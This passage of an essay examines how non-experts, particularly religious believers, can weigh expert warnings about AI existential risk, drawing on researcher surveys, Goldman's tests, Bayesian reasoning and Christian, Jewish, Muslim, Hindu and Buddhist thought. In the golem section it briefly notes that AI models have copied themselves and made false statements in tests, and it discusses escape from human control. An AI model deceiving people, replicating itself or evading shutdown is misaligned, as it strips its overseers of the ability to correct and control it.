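Two appeals in 2023 introduced the danger to people who had never heard of Yudkowsky or Bostrom. In March the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Bengio, Russell and Musk signed it, but no leading laboratory stopped. In May the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement, which Wells quotes for Christian readers. Its signatories wanted the world to treat preventing human extinction by AI as "a global priority", alongside preventing pandemics and nuclear war. They included Bengio, Altman and Geoffrey Hinton, who did much of the early research behind modern AI.

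The May statement contains no argument and no estimate of how likely extinction is. Readers who could not judge the risk themselves could rely only on who had signed it, and a churchgoer might disagree with many of the signatories about God, the soul and the purpose of human life.

### What surveys of AI researchers show

People who sign a statement are not a fair sample of their profession. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed AI researchers more broadly for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. In October 2023 they wrote to about 20,000 people who had published in six leading AI conferences and journals the year before. They offered $50 for taking part and described the topic vaguely to avoid attracting people with strong views on risk. They received 2,778 responses, a rate of 15 per cent.

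The researchers asked 1,321 of these people how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The median answer was 5 per cent, but a minority gave very high figures, which raised the mean to 16.2 per cent. The middle 90 per cent of answers ran from 0 to 70 per cent (Kauk, 2026, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*). About two-thirds of respondents thought that AI better than humans at every task was more likely to turn out well than badly, but nearly half of these optimists still saw at least a 5 per cent chance of something as bad as extinction.

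The wording of the question affected the answers. Grace and colleagues asked another 661 respondents about extinction or disempowerment caused specifically by people's inability to control AI. The median answer was 10 per cent, twice the median for the broader question about all the ways AI could cause such an outcome, although one cause cannot be more probable than all of them together. Each person saw only one version, so no individual was inconsistent, but the result suggests that the figures are rough impressions rather than calculations.

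Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticised the survey, and others suspected that worried researchers had been keener to reply. Katja Grace, who led the work, answers in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that respondents who had given little or no thought to the effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5 per cent, so activists cannot have produced that figure. This is a good defence of the sample, but it is less reassuring about the quality of the estimate, since people who had barely considered the question gave the same one.

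A team at University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers the open question "What worries you most about AI?" and concluded, in Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, that existential threat was not their main concern. The team complained, as quoted in Tech Brew (2025), that "the loud voices of a few powerful people" were drowning out the range of opinion in the field. AI Impacts points out that the survey had a response rate of only 4 per cent. Even if the result is representative, a researcher can put the chance of extinction at 5 per cent and still worry most about misinformation, which is already happening.

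More recent surveys have asked different questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports forecasts made in May and June 2026 by a panel of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and people from industry. One question was how likely AI was, by 2100, to directly cause a catastrophe that killed more than a tenth of the world's population within a five-year period. The median expert put the chance at 2 per cent if AI progressed slowly up to 2030, and at 10 per cent if it progressed so rapidly that by 2030 it could match the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

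These numbers cannot show whether researchers have become more afraid of extinction since 2023, but opinion about how fast AI should advance seems to have changed. In 2023, 35 per cent of respondents said that slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, and 38 per cent said faster. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced systems. Differences in wording and in who replied may explain part of the gap.

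### Goldman's tests

In a 2001 article, *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman asked how a layperson can choose between experts who disagree. He proposed five kinds of evidence: the arguments the experts give, how far other experts agree with them, their credentials, their interests and their track record.

Laypeople cannot follow all of an expert's reasoning, but Goldman thought they could often notice when one side answers an objection and the other ignores it. He admitted that a fluent debater may win without being right. Some AI experts seem never to have encountered the arguments for AI risk. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey whose title uses slang for the probability of catastrophe, found that many skilled researchers knew little about the central ideas of AI safety, and that those who knew least were the least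 concerned. Experts who dismiss an argument without knowing it have not answered it, but the pattern may also arise because people who already fear AI are more likely to study its dangers.

Agreement counts as evidence only if the people who agree have at least partly made up their own minds. Goldman imagined a guru whose followers believe whatever he tells them. Once a listener has heard the guru, the followers' agreement adds no evidence, however many there are. Kauk found a modern equivalent by putting the 2023 survey question to 241 AI language models from 33 developers. Their median answer was 10 per cent, and the middle 90 per cent of models answered between 3.5 and 15.8 per cent, a far narrower range than that of the human respondents. Nearly a fifth of the models' explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters. Kauk concludes that the models are probably echoing what people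 have written. The same answer from five chatbots therefore does not amount to five separate opinions.

Experts disagree widely. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates of the risk from below 0.01 per cent, by the French computer scientist Yann LeCun, to 99.9 per cent, by Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher. It is easy to find a consensus by asking a self-selected group. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that, among people who had chosen to attend a public event at Harvard on AI and existential risk, the median answer was around 50 per cent before anyone had spoken.

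Disagreement on this scale is a reason to distrust anyone who is certain in either direction, but it does not justify treating the risk as zero. A driver who learned that engineers' estimates of a bridge's chance of collapse ranged from 0 to 70 per cent would look for another route.

Credentials help readers judge how much weight to give each person an article cites. Goswami, writing in Premier Christianity, supports a warning about superintelligence by citing Hinton, Bostrom and the former British prime minister Rishi Sunak. Of the three, only Hinton has built AI systems, although Bostrom has studied the argument for longer. But credentials cannot settle the dispute among the most distinguished experts. Hinton, Bengio and LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computer science's highest honour, for the same line of research, yet *The AI Risk Spectrum* gives Hinton's estimate of the risk as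 10 to 20 per cent and Bengio's as 20 per cent, both at least a thousand times LeCun's.

The type of expertise also matters, because building AI systems and forecasting their effects on the world are different skills. Grace and colleagues say their respondents had no known talent for forecasting. "Superforecasters", people who have done unusually well in forecasting tournaments, have demonstrated that talent. Kauk notes that in an earlier study their estimates of existential risk differed from those of subject experts by a factor of roughly ten. However, superforecasters usually know less about the technology, and they earned their reputation on predictions that could be checked fairly soon.

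Experts' interests are easier for an outsider to see. When evangelical leaders wrote to President Trump about AI in 2025, they cited Musk and Altman among their authorities. Both men have large financial stakes in the technology. A company head may gain from a frightening forecast, since it implies that the product is very powerful, or that only a few careful firms should be allowed to make it. Companies can also gain from reassuring people, because frightened voters demand regulation. LeCun worked for Meta for more than a decade, and safety researchers depend on donors who believe in the danger. Hardly anyone with technical knowledge is free of interests, so it is useful to compare the views of people whose interests differ.

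Expert warnings are most telling when they come from people who give something up to make them. Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after three years working there and at OpenAI. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduces his announcement, in which he wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He added, "This is not a marketing stunt," and claimed that senior people soften their views in public. Giving up such a job is good evidence that he was sincere, though he may still be wrong. His account of private conversations was hearsay, but other researchers then gave their own views. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, put the chance of extinction within a decade at more than 10 per cent. Geoffrey Irving, formerly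 of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put it at about 50 per cent, without giving a date. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes the alignment researcher Paul Christiano on a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term".

In 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which asks the American government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately slow the automation of AI research. Their support is hard to interpret. The signatories might lose money if progress slowed, which makes their appeal more credible. But they asked for measures that would bind their competitors too, and they did not promise to stop work in the meantime.

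Goldman thought the most promising way for outsiders to judge experts was by their track records. Someone who cannot follow an astronomer's calculation of an eclipse can still see whether it happens when predicted. Nobody can wait to see whether a forecast of extinction comes true, but people can check how well the same experts predict other things. In 2023, the researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues thought it would take 27 years for AI to have an even chance of being able to solve a long-standing mathematical problem, such as one of the Clay Mathematics Institute's Millennium Prize problems. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* notes that by October 2026 OpenAI was already publishing a collection of manuscripts to share AI's progress in mathematics. Forecasts of more general abilities have also changed quickly. A similar survey in 2022 gave machines an even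 chance of outperforming people at every task by 2060, and a year later respondents put the date at 2047. The 2023 forecasts were also hard to reconcile with each other, since respondents gave machines an even chance of being able to take over every occupation only by 2116, although an occupation is little more than a collection of tasks.

A more recent forecast is already close to being exceeded. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), panellists predicted how long a software task AI could complete with 80 per cent reliability by the end of the year, measured by the time a human expert would need. The median expert forecast was 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed in May, the testing organisation METR had measured one model at 3.1 hours.

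Experts have tended to underestimate the speed of progress, at least on these questions. They may not have underestimated the danger, because that also depends on what safeguards people build and use. Still, the record is a reason to take less comfort from expert forecasts that powerful AI is a long way off.

### How far one warning should change a belief

Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability when new evidence arrives, shows why these tests matter. To use it, a listener needs to estimate how likely the danger was before the warning, how likely the expert would be to give the warning if the danger were real, and how likely if it were not.

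Suppose a listener thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that a danger is real, and that a certain expert would have a 90 per cent chance of giving a warning if it were real and a 30 per cent chance if it were not. In 1,000 such cases, the danger would be real in 50, and the expert would give a warning in 45 of those. The expert would also give a warning in 285 of the 950 cases without danger. The danger would therefore be real in 45 of the 330 cases with a warning, so a warning should raise the listener's belief from 5 per cent to about 14 per cent.

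Suppose the expert works for a company that profits when people think its product is dangerously powerful. The listener may decide that such a person would give the warning 60 per cent of the time even if there were no danger. That makes 570 false alarms instead of 285, so the danger is real in 45 of the 615 worlds where the expert gives the warning, or about 7 per cent. The commercial motive removes most of the warning's value as evidence, though it doesn't show that the warning is false.

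The same result follows from a short formula, in which odds of 1 to 19 are another way of writing 5 per cent:

odds after the warning = odds before × (chance of a warning if the danger is real ÷ chance of a warning if it is not)

For the independent expert the fraction in brackets is 3, and for the company's expert it is 1.5.

The speaker's religion matters in the formula only if it changes how likely the speaker is to give a warning when the danger is real or when it is not. If an atheist would give the warning 90 per cent of the time when the danger is real and 30 per cent when it is not, and a Christian with the same training would do so equally often, their warnings deserve equal weight. A preacher who announces the end of the world at every new invention is 90 per cent likely to give a warning in either case, so the fraction is 1 and the listener's belief should stay at 5 per cent. A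 Christian engineer who is confident that God will protect humanity might be slow to raise an alarm. If she would do so 60 per cent of the time when the danger is real and only 10 per cent when it is not, her warning should raise the listener's belief to 24 per cent. Her faith makes her warning stronger evidence because it makes her less inclined to give one. The same would hold for an atheist who gives a warning despite longing for the immortality that AI might bring.

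The formula also shows why independence matters. If two independent experts of the 90-and-30 kind both give a warning, the listener's belief should rise to about 32 per cent, but if one is only repeating the other, the belief should stay at 14 per cent. A listener who took the initial 5 per cent from the survey by Grace and colleagues has already counted the opinion of AI researchers, and should not count it again in full when one of them gives a warning on television.

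Reassurance is evidence too. If an expert who would warn 90 per cent of the time when the danger is real says there is nothing to fear, a listener who put the danger at 5 per cent should lower that to less than 1 per cent. This drop seems far too large, because 90 per cent overstates how reliably most experts would warn. About half of the researchers in the 2023 survey put the risk below 10 per cent, so if the danger is real, many competent people have failed to see it.

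### Religious grounds for listening to unbelievers

Several of Christianity's most influential writers thought that people of faith should take guidance from those who reject God, at least about the natural world. A believer might accept the arithmetic but doubt this.

In *On Christian Teaching*, Augustine compared the truths he found in pagan philosophers to the gold and silver that, according to Exodus, the Israelites took with them when they escaped from slavery in Egypt. The philosophers had not created these truths, he wrote, but had dug them out of the mines of God's providence, and Christians could take them and put them to better use. In his commentary on Genesis, he added a practical reason to take unbelievers' knowledge seriously. They often know a good deal about the earth and the stars from reason and observation, and if they hear a Christian talking nonsense on these subjects,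 they are unlikely to believe him about the resurrection.

Aquinas held that every truth, no matter who speaks it, comes from the Holy Spirit. John Calvin, the sixteenth-century Protestant reformer, agreed, though he thought sin had damaged human reason much more than Aquinas did. In his *Institutes* he admired pagan achievements in law, medicine and mathematics, and warned that Christians who despise truth, wherever it appears, insult the Spirit who gave it.

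The Second Vatican Council applied the idea to modern science in section 36 of *Gaudium et spes*. The bishops taught that created things have their own laws, which people must discover by the methods proper to each science, and that honest research never truly conflicts with faith. They regretted that some Christians had thought otherwise, citing a book on Galileo in a footnote. A chemist needs no bishop's approval for a result in chemistry, but in the council's view she is not free to use it as though there were no God.

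None of this makes any particular claim about AI more likely to be true. Augustine's comparison assumes that the treasure is real gold, and a believer still needs something like Goldman's tests to check whether it is. Exodus also contains a caution, since the Israelites later melted down their gold earrings to make an idol.

In the 1940s, the Swiss theologian Emil Brunner suggested that sin distorts people's reasoning more the closer a subject comes to their relationship with God. In his view, it hardly affects mathematics, affects the study of human beings more, and affects theology most. If he is right, a Christian can trust an unbelieving engineer about how a model behaved in a test, but should be slower to trust the same engineer about what a person is or what would make a future worth having. An unbeliever who rejects Brunner's explanation can accept much the same ranking, because people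 reason worse about subjects in which they have a personal stake.

### Christian scientists on the warnings of September 2026

A week after Coxon's resignation, Evangelicals Now's *AI takeover* asked several British Christians, most of them scientists, what they thought of the danger. By then Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had called for the AI race to slow down, and Musk, Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had publicly supported the call.

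Gavin Merrifield, general secretary of the organisation Christians in Science, was "a little cynical", pointing out that the companies had begun urging caution just when their investments and proposed share prices looked shaky. In Bayesian terms, this raises the probability that they would give the warning even if there were no danger. That is a fair reason to discount what Amodei and Altman say. It is less clear that talk of catastrophe would help a company with nervous investors, and the objection does not apply to people who do not run companies. Merrifield acknowledged that AI "potentially endangers much" and added that people outside the industry had been calling for caution for many years. Their warnings cannot be a response to share prices in 2026, so a listener who shares his suspicion should give them more weight than the companies' warnings.

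John Wyatt, a research scientist who belongs to the AI Christian Partnership, thought human extinction "seems overblown". But he had little doubt that AI agents could do catastrophic damage to computer and internet systems, especially in the hands of malicious people. His position is close to that of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel. The median expert gave a 62 per cent chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage, and the median superforecaster gave 70 per cent. Both groups thought the most likely causes were errors in critical infrastructure and cyberattacks. Someone who agrees with Wyatt rejects the most extreme forecast but still has ample reason to support safety measures. "Overblown" is also vague. Someone might call a 10 per cent estimate overblown but believe the chance is 1 per cent, which would still be an enormous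 risk when the outcome is everyone's death.

David Watts, a biophysicist and materials scientist, made the most religious objection. He called the belief that superintelligence is inevitable "a myth, based upon a materialist worldview". Materialism is the view that everything that exists, including the mind, is physical. Rejecting a forecast merely because materialists make it would be the genetic fallacy, but their worldview is relevant when the forecast depends on it as a premise, as some forecasts do.

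One common argument that a computer could have human intelligence has two premises: the brain is a physical system that produces intelligence, and a powerful enough computer could imitate any physical system. A Christian who believes, with Aquinas, that the intellect is not the work of any bodily organ can reject the first premise, and the argument then fails. The same Christian has good reason to dismiss Kurzweil's plan to live forever as a computer upload, or Bostrom's estimate that the future could contain 10^58 simulated people, since both assume that a program could be a person.

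Other forecasts make no assumption about the mind and extrapolate from what AI systems have done in tests or how quickly they have improved. A doctrine of the soul may imply that machines will never be able to do certain tasks, such as original mathematics. Evidence can count against such a doctrine, and some already has. If the doctrine implies only that machines will do those tasks without understanding them, it gives no reason to expect that they will do them badly.

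The word "inevitable" is also a problem, because many of those who warn about superintelligence want to ban it, which would make no sense if nobody could prevent it. Watts's objection is better aimed at people who say that somebody is bound to build superintelligence and that it might as well be them.

Watts also gave reasons that have nothing to do with materialism. He argued that machines could replace humanity only by means of robots, which need electricity, whereas people lived without it for millennia. He added that superintelligent robots, if they ever existed, would probably split into factions and destroy one another. Neither point is very reassuring. An engineered disease would not require robots. The people who lived without electricity were far fewer than today's eight billion, who depend on it for pumped water, refrigerated medicine and much of their food supply. A war between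 superintelligent factions could also kill everyone living where it was fought.

David Wilkinson, an astrophysicist and minister at Durham University, saw hype both in companies that seek money to build a utopia and in media and politicians "fearful of Armageddon". Suspicion of both sides is a sensible start if it leads people to check the claims. People who stop at "everybody exaggerates" have a reason to ignore all the evidence.

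### What a secular reader can take from a religious leader

Religious leaders have expertise, but seldom in AI. When the Catholic bishops of the United States wrote to Congress in June 2025 with ethical principles for AI policy, they acknowledged that they were not technical experts. Wells quotes the American writer Jeffrey Bilbro, who similarly says he does not know enough about computers to judge whether the doomsday scenarios are plausible, but claims to know enough about people, himself included, to say that relying on AI will erode their virtues.

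These admissions separate two kinds of testimony that speakers often combine. "There is a 10 per cent chance that AI will kill everyone, so the companies must stop" contains a forecast and a moral judgement. An AI researcher may have some authority on the forecast, but a degree in computer science does not help to answer whether a company may expose eight billion people to such a risk without asking them. Someone could accept the 10 per cent forecast and still want the companies to continue because AI might cure diseases. A Christian can therefore consistently believe Hubinger's account of how models behave and disagree with him about what Anthropic ought to do.

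Factual claims and value judgements cannot always be separated cleanly. "Safe enough" is both a claim about probabilities and a judgement about what people may be asked to bear. Bilbro's remark about virtue is partly a prediction, which psychologists could test by following people who use AI heavily and people who do not. A pastor's experience is relevant evidence, but the people who come to a pastor for help are not a random sample.

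A secular reader should learn very little about whether AI is dangerous from a religious leader's warning alone. Popes have warned about the misuse of technology for generations and would probably warn about AI whether or not it could escape human control, so their warnings are weak evidence that it could. If a bishop is worried because he talked to Bengio, the reader should not count the bishop's opinion as evidence separate from Bengio's. The bishop is a better source on other matters of fact, such as what the people in his diocese hope and fear from AI, although he may be more or less worried than they are.

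Moral testimony is harder to assess. Many philosophers see something wrong with adopting a moral view simply because somebody else holds it, though they see no such problem when a patient accepts a doctor's diagnosis. Goldman's tests are also harder to apply, because no observable event, such as a predicted eclipse, can show who was right about morality. Outsiders can examine the churches' history, but it is mixed. Quakers were among the earliest organised opponents of slavery, while other Christians used the Bible to defend it. Interests need checking too, because a denomination with shrinking congregations may welcome a subject that makes it look relevant, and campaign groups have helped to organise some religious meetings on AI.

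Agreement among experts is more useful if they reached it independently. Three bishops who cite the same papal document count as roughly one opinion. If a Catholic, a Buddhist and an atheist follower of Kant start from different premises and all conclude that nobody may gamble with other people's lives for profit, their agreement is harder to explain away as the habit of a single tradition.

But a secular reader can usually learn from a religious leader without deferring to them. Moral arguments, unlike the inside of a neural network, are open to anyone willing to think about them. For example, a bishop might point out that a study of AI's benefits counts people only as workers and customers, and so leaves out a woman with advanced dementia. The reader can check the study for that omission.

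## Jewish, Muslim, Hindu and Buddhist approaches to AI risk

Agreement among religions about AI means more if they reached it separately. Between May 2024 and January 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a campaign body, published guest essays on its website by a Hindu, a Jewish, a Muslim and a Buddhist writer. Each writer spoke for himself and the institute chose to publish him, so the essays cannot show what the four religions think. Rulings by Jewish and Muslim legal bodies are a useful comparison because those bodies were answering questions from their own communities.

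### The golem

A golem is a figure of earth that a holy or learned person brings to life. The word comes from Psalm 139, where it describes the speaker's unformed body in the sight of God. *Three Golems I Have Known* (Dauber, 2023) recounts a story from the Talmud, the central collection of rabbinic law and debate, in which the rabbi Rava creates a man and sends him to Rabbi Zera. Zera speaks to the man, gets no answer and tells him to return to his dust. Later writers gave instructions for making a golem. In one medieval commentary, the maker buries the figure and walks round it 442 times while reciting sequences of Hebrew letters. To destroy it, the maker walks backwards and recites the sequences in reverse.

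The golem first becomes dangerous in the story of Elijah of Chelm, a sixteenth-century Polish rabbi who brought one to life by fixing the name of God to its forehead. It kept growing, and Elijah, afraid that it would "destroy the world", tore the name off. The golem scratched his face before it turned back to dust. *Halakhic Responses to Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Machines* (Nevins, 2019) takes this account from Jacob Emden, an eighteenth-century authority on Jewish law and a descendant of Elijah. The best-known version takes place in Prague, where Rabbi Judah Loew makes a golem to protect the Jews and it runs out of control. According to Aish's *AI and the Golem*, Loew deactivates it and leaves it in the synagogue attic in case anyone needs it again.

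Elijah's golem became dangerous just by growing, and he could stop it only because he noticed in time and could still reach its forehead. Nevins mentions a Talmudic teaching that the universe kept expanding until God told it "enough", and suggests that restraining AI may be harder than creating it. Dauber's reading is bleaker, because he holds that nobody can make a golem without God's name or control what that name does, so the maker is bound to fail. This works as a reading of the legend, but nothing about a computer corresponds to God's name, so Dauber's reading gives no reason to think that AI must escape control.

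The legend is also a poor guide to how control might fail. A golem has one body and can be stopped by changing the word on its forehead. It does not copy itself or make false statements, both of which AI models have done in tests. Someone who learned about control from golem stories would put too much trust in an off switch. Eliezer Simcha Weiss, who took part in talks at the Vatican for the Chief Rabbinate of Israel, recalls in *The Illusion of Algor-Ethics* (2026) that he began with the golem of Prague to explain the existential risk of AI. The story is a good introduction because it makes loss of control easy to picture, but the listener still needs the evidence.

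### Whether people may make minds

In the Talmud, the rabbi Rava makes a man, and nobody blames him for it. Rava says that people could create a world if they were righteous enough, and two other rabbis make a calf every Sabbath eve and eat it. Jewish law therefore allows for artificial creatures, and its experts have argued about their status.

Emden's father, Tzvi Ashkenazi, asked whether a golem could count as one of the ten people needed for communal prayer. He concluded that it could not, because Rabbi Zera had destroyed one, which would have been wrong if it could be useful in this way. Ashkenazi added that destroying the golem was not murder, because he read Genesis 9 as protecting only a human being formed inside another human being.

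Nevins applied this tradition to AI in a ruling that the law committee of Conservative Judaism, a movement between Orthodoxy and Reform, approved by 18 votes to none. He allows a robot to carry a prayer book to someone who cannot walk, but not to perform the commandment itself, because a machine cannot love, fear failure or feel responsible. He thinks Jews should defend this distinction between people and machines.

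In *On AI, Jewish Thought Has Something Distinct to Say* (2024), Kalman, a research fellow at the Shalom Hartman Institute, a Jewish research centre, understands the image of God as depending partly on being biologically human and partly on whether others recognise someone as human, with degrees of personhood in borderline cases. He therefore wants people to consider seriously whether machines that present themselves as persons should have some of that status. He thinks this would protect human beings, because people who dismiss a machine that can do everything a clerk does may start to dismiss the clerk as well. Kalman contrasts his view with that of the Southern Baptist Convention, which denies personhood to any AI, however humanlike. He admits that judging worth by behaviour could harm people with disabilities, so he insists that biology must count too. This condition protects them but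 leaves open how much a machine's behaviour should count.

The disagreement matters for safety. Ashkenazi's reasoning implies that an operator who shuts down a dangerous system wrongs nobody. If the system is partly a person, the operator needs to justify the shutdown, and may hesitate when there is little time.

Kalman also thinks it is less dangerous, religiously and morally, to see AI as humanity's child than as a god. God made human beings in his image and gave them laws, and they have broken them ever since. Kalman writes that Jews call the alignment problem "all of history". He hopes the comparison will make developers more careful, since even a perfect lawgiver did not get reliable obedience. But developers cannot assume they are safe from disobedient machines, as God was from disobedient humans.

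Some Muslim writers doubt that people can create a mind. In *The Future and the Artificial*, Chaudhary (2024), a visiting scholar at Cambridge, compares AI engineers to Pharaoh's sorcerers in the Qur'an, who made their staffs and ropes look like living snakes until God gave real life to the staff of Moses. He holds that life belongs to God, so engineers can only imitate it. He objects to the deception and to the power it gives a few people. *Artificial Intelligence, Robotics and Transhumanism in Islamic Thought*, by Engels, reports two further Muslim objections, one to robots in human form, because of the prohibition on making images of people, and another to technology that would alter *fitra*, the nature God gave to human beings.

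Buddhists do not believe in a creator who alone may give life, and they hold that no being has a fixed self, so the line between people and machines may matter less to them. Engels mentions that South Korea's Jogye Order recently ordained a humanoid robot named Gabi as a lay practitioner, though one ceremony is little evidence of what Buddhists think about machine minds. Buddhists also have a reason for caution, because they aim to end the suffering of all sentient beings and a machine that could suffer would add to it.

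### Trusteeship, public welfare and the right to refuse

Chaudhary takes his second warning from the golden calf. In the Qur'an, a man called al-Samiri persuades the Israelites to melt down their gold to make a calf while Moses is away, and they worship it because it seems to make a lowing sound. Chaudhary compares the gold to the books and art that companies melt down into training data, and the worshippers to people who have given their hearts to "the fantasy of AGI". He fears that people will submit to AI and to whoever owns it, not that a machine will become cleverer than everyone.

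He even objects to asking what a positive future with AI would look like, because the question assumes that AI's arrival is settled. He answers that people must keep the option to refuse AI, individually and collectively, without disadvantage.

Refusing AI is a good safeguard against passive loss of control. A patient could insist on a human doctor, and a town could keep chatbots out of its school, so the skills needed to live without AI would survive. Individual refusal does not protect against an engineered disease or an AI system that has escaped its makers, because both would also reach people who had refused. Collective refusal would help only if it bound the developers, some of whom work in other countries. Someone who shares Chaudhary's aim and also fears catastrophe therefore needs an international agreement, which Chaudhary does not propose.

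The International Islamic Fiqh Academy brings together scholars of *fiqh*, or Islamic jurisprudence, under the Organisation of Islamic Cooperation, an alliance of mostly Muslim-majority states. Its council met in Doha in May 2025 and ruled in *Resolution No. 258 (3/26) Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that developing and using AI is permissible by default, following an old maxim that worldly things are lawful unless religious law forbids them. The council attached six conditions, including that AI must bring benefit and prevent harm, and must not threaten individual, social or national security.

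A system likely to escape control would fail both conditions. But the council did not say how likely a harm must be, and because the default is permission, objectors must prove their case. With limited nuclear war, the American Catholic bishops had instead put the burden of proof on those who claimed that such a war could stay limited.

*Toward an Islamic Ethics and Fiqh of Artificial Intelligence* (AbuTaleb, Alkiek and colleagues, 2026) offers a method for weighing such harms. It begins with *khilafa*, or trusteeship, which is much like the Christian idea of stewardship. It applies the Prophet Muhammad's saying that everyone is a shepherd, responsible for a flock, to developers whose products shape the minds of billions. Its other main idea is *maslaha*, or public welfare, which jurists measure by five things that Islamic law exists to protect: religion, life, intellect, lineage and property.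 When a technology produces both benefit and harm, preventing the harm comes first. Jurists may also forbid something harmless in itself because it opens the way to harm.

AbuTaleb and colleagues test the method on fatwas written by AI, which could help Muslims who live far from any scholar. But AI models still misapply precedents, and false guidance damages religion itself. AbuTaleb and colleagues would therefore let scholars use AI for research but forbid it to issue rulings.

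The same reasoning should apply more strongly to a technology that endangered everyone's life, but it would need a threshold, because nearly everything useful might do some harm. A jurist who always put preventing harm first would have to forbid surgery, for example. AbuTaleb and colleagues rank problems partly by how many people they affect, how severe they are and how certain they are. A 5 per cent chance of human extinction would rank at the top for people affected and severity but low for certainty, and their ranking does not specify how to combine these criteria.

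They are clearer about blame. Because a machine has no will, they hold the people who design, deploy or use it liable for harm. They also say developers can constrain an AI system's behaviour through design choices, though most alignment researchers would be less confident of this. If the researchers are right, the case for liability is stronger, because a company that releases a system it knows it cannot constrain has taken the risk deliberately.

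Governments in the Islamic world have a different worry, which is that they will be left behind. The Islamic World Educational, Scientific and Cultural Organization (ICESCO) prepared a charter on AI for its member states. In a background paper, *Islamic World Artificial Intelligence Charter* (2024), ICESCO's director-general warns that the Islamic world may receive only 2 per cent of AI's global benefits by 2030. The paper describes AI as a continuation of Islam's scientific traditions. According to the *Riyadh Charter on Artificial Intelligence for the Islamic World* (2026), by ICESCO and the Saudi state agency SDAIA, 53 member countries approved the charter in March 2025. AbuTaleb and colleagues likewise want Muslim societies to build their own models and computing centres, so that they do not depend on a few American firms. People who feel left behind have reason to distrust a worldwide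 halt, since it could make the leaders' advantage permanent.

The charter, too, has some connection to the campaigners. The first model ICESCO lists is the Asilomar AI principles, agreed in 2017 at a conference that the Future of Life Institute organised. Nevins discusses the same principles in his ruling.

### Welfare and spiritual growth

In *A Hindu Perspective on AI Risks and Opportunities*, Pandya (2024) judges AI by whether it improves human welfare, protects the environment and helps people grow spiritually. Pandya trained as a psychiatrist and helps lead the All World Gayatri Pariwar, a Hindu movement that his grandfather founded. He relies on *dharma*, the duty to act for the good of society and the cosmos, and *seva*, selfless service. By these standards, an AI system that diagnoses disease or helps farmers is worthwhile.

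The spiritual test is harder to pass. Hindus hope for *moksha*, or liberation, usually understood as release from the cycle of death and rebirth. Pandya believes that people move towards it by choosing freely and taking responsibility for their actions. A system that made their decisions could therefore harm them even while making them healthier and richer. His greatest fear is that algorithms will control everything and people will become irrelevant, with no idea whether their lives make any difference. This is similar to the gradual disempowerment that some secular researchers describe, but Pandya worries less about who holds power than about whether life still has a purpose.

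In *Why Hindus Should be AI Optimists*, published in the magazine Hinduism Today, Katir (2026) welcomes much of what Pandya fears. He expects that machines may one day do the work that occupies 95 per cent of people. That would give ordinary families time for the long meditation once possible mainly for monks and the old. But he also predicts that the largest group will spend its days on personalised games and films, which concedes much of Pandya's case.

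Katir accepts that someone could use AI to make a highly contagious weapon, and that misuse could in principle annihilate humanity. He calls such a catastrophe "profoundly unlikely" because he believes the Gods guide events on Earth, with Ganesha keeping the divine plan. This argument has the same weakness as a Christian's general trust in providence, since divine guidance did not prevent past plagues and wars. Katir also notes that people survived the invention of nuclear weapons by making treaties and building institutions, which is a reason to do the same for AI.

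Katir's belief in rebirth could also support caution. Wygnanski found self-interest a weak motive for protecting distant generations. But Katir expects most of his readers to be reincarnated and see the world 500 years from now, and anyone who believes this has a selfish reason to look after it.

### Captured attention

Hershock (2025), in *A Buddhist Perspective on AI*, worries about machines that give people exactly what they want, whereas most warnings about AI concern machines that do something their users do not want. Hershock directs an Asian studies programme at the East-West Center in Honolulu. He starts from karma, which he takes to mean that people's lives follow from their values and intentions and from how they act on them. In his view, people can change their karma, and so reduce suffering, but they have to begin by training their attention, because someone who cannot choose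 what to attend to cannot freely decide what to aim for.

Technology companies earn money by capturing that attention. Their systems record what holds a person's interest, predict what the person will want next and supply it, which strengthens the craving. Choosing becomes almost effortless, and in Hershock's view this removes the practice through which people become free, until they can no longer tell a choice from a compulsion. He calls this an existential risk and expects such dangers to become real within a decade or two.

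Hershock describes the alignment problem as how to make AI deliver what its designers and users want. Solving it would still leave what he calls the "alignment predicament", and could make it worse, because people's wants conflict and AI amplifies them.

Hershock's account also changes what counts as a catastrophe. Under Bostrom's definition, a disaster that leaves everyone alive is existential only if the damage is drastic and permanent. Hershock believes that people can still recover their freedom of attention together, so the harm he describes is grave but not yet existential in that sense. It could become permanent, because people who had lost that freedom would need it to notice and repair the loss. Whether AI can damage attention this badly is a question for psychologists, and Hershock offers no measurements.

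In the summary of a talk, *Existential Risk or Evolutionary Opportunity?*, Hershock also calls the existential risks of artificial superintelligence undeniable. Like Hershock, Fortney (2025) finds a lesson about attention in Buddhism. *The Attention Economy and the Right to Attention*, published in the Journal of Buddhist Ethics, uses texts from two major Buddhist traditions to argue that people have more than a right to direct their attention as they please.

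### What they want people to give up

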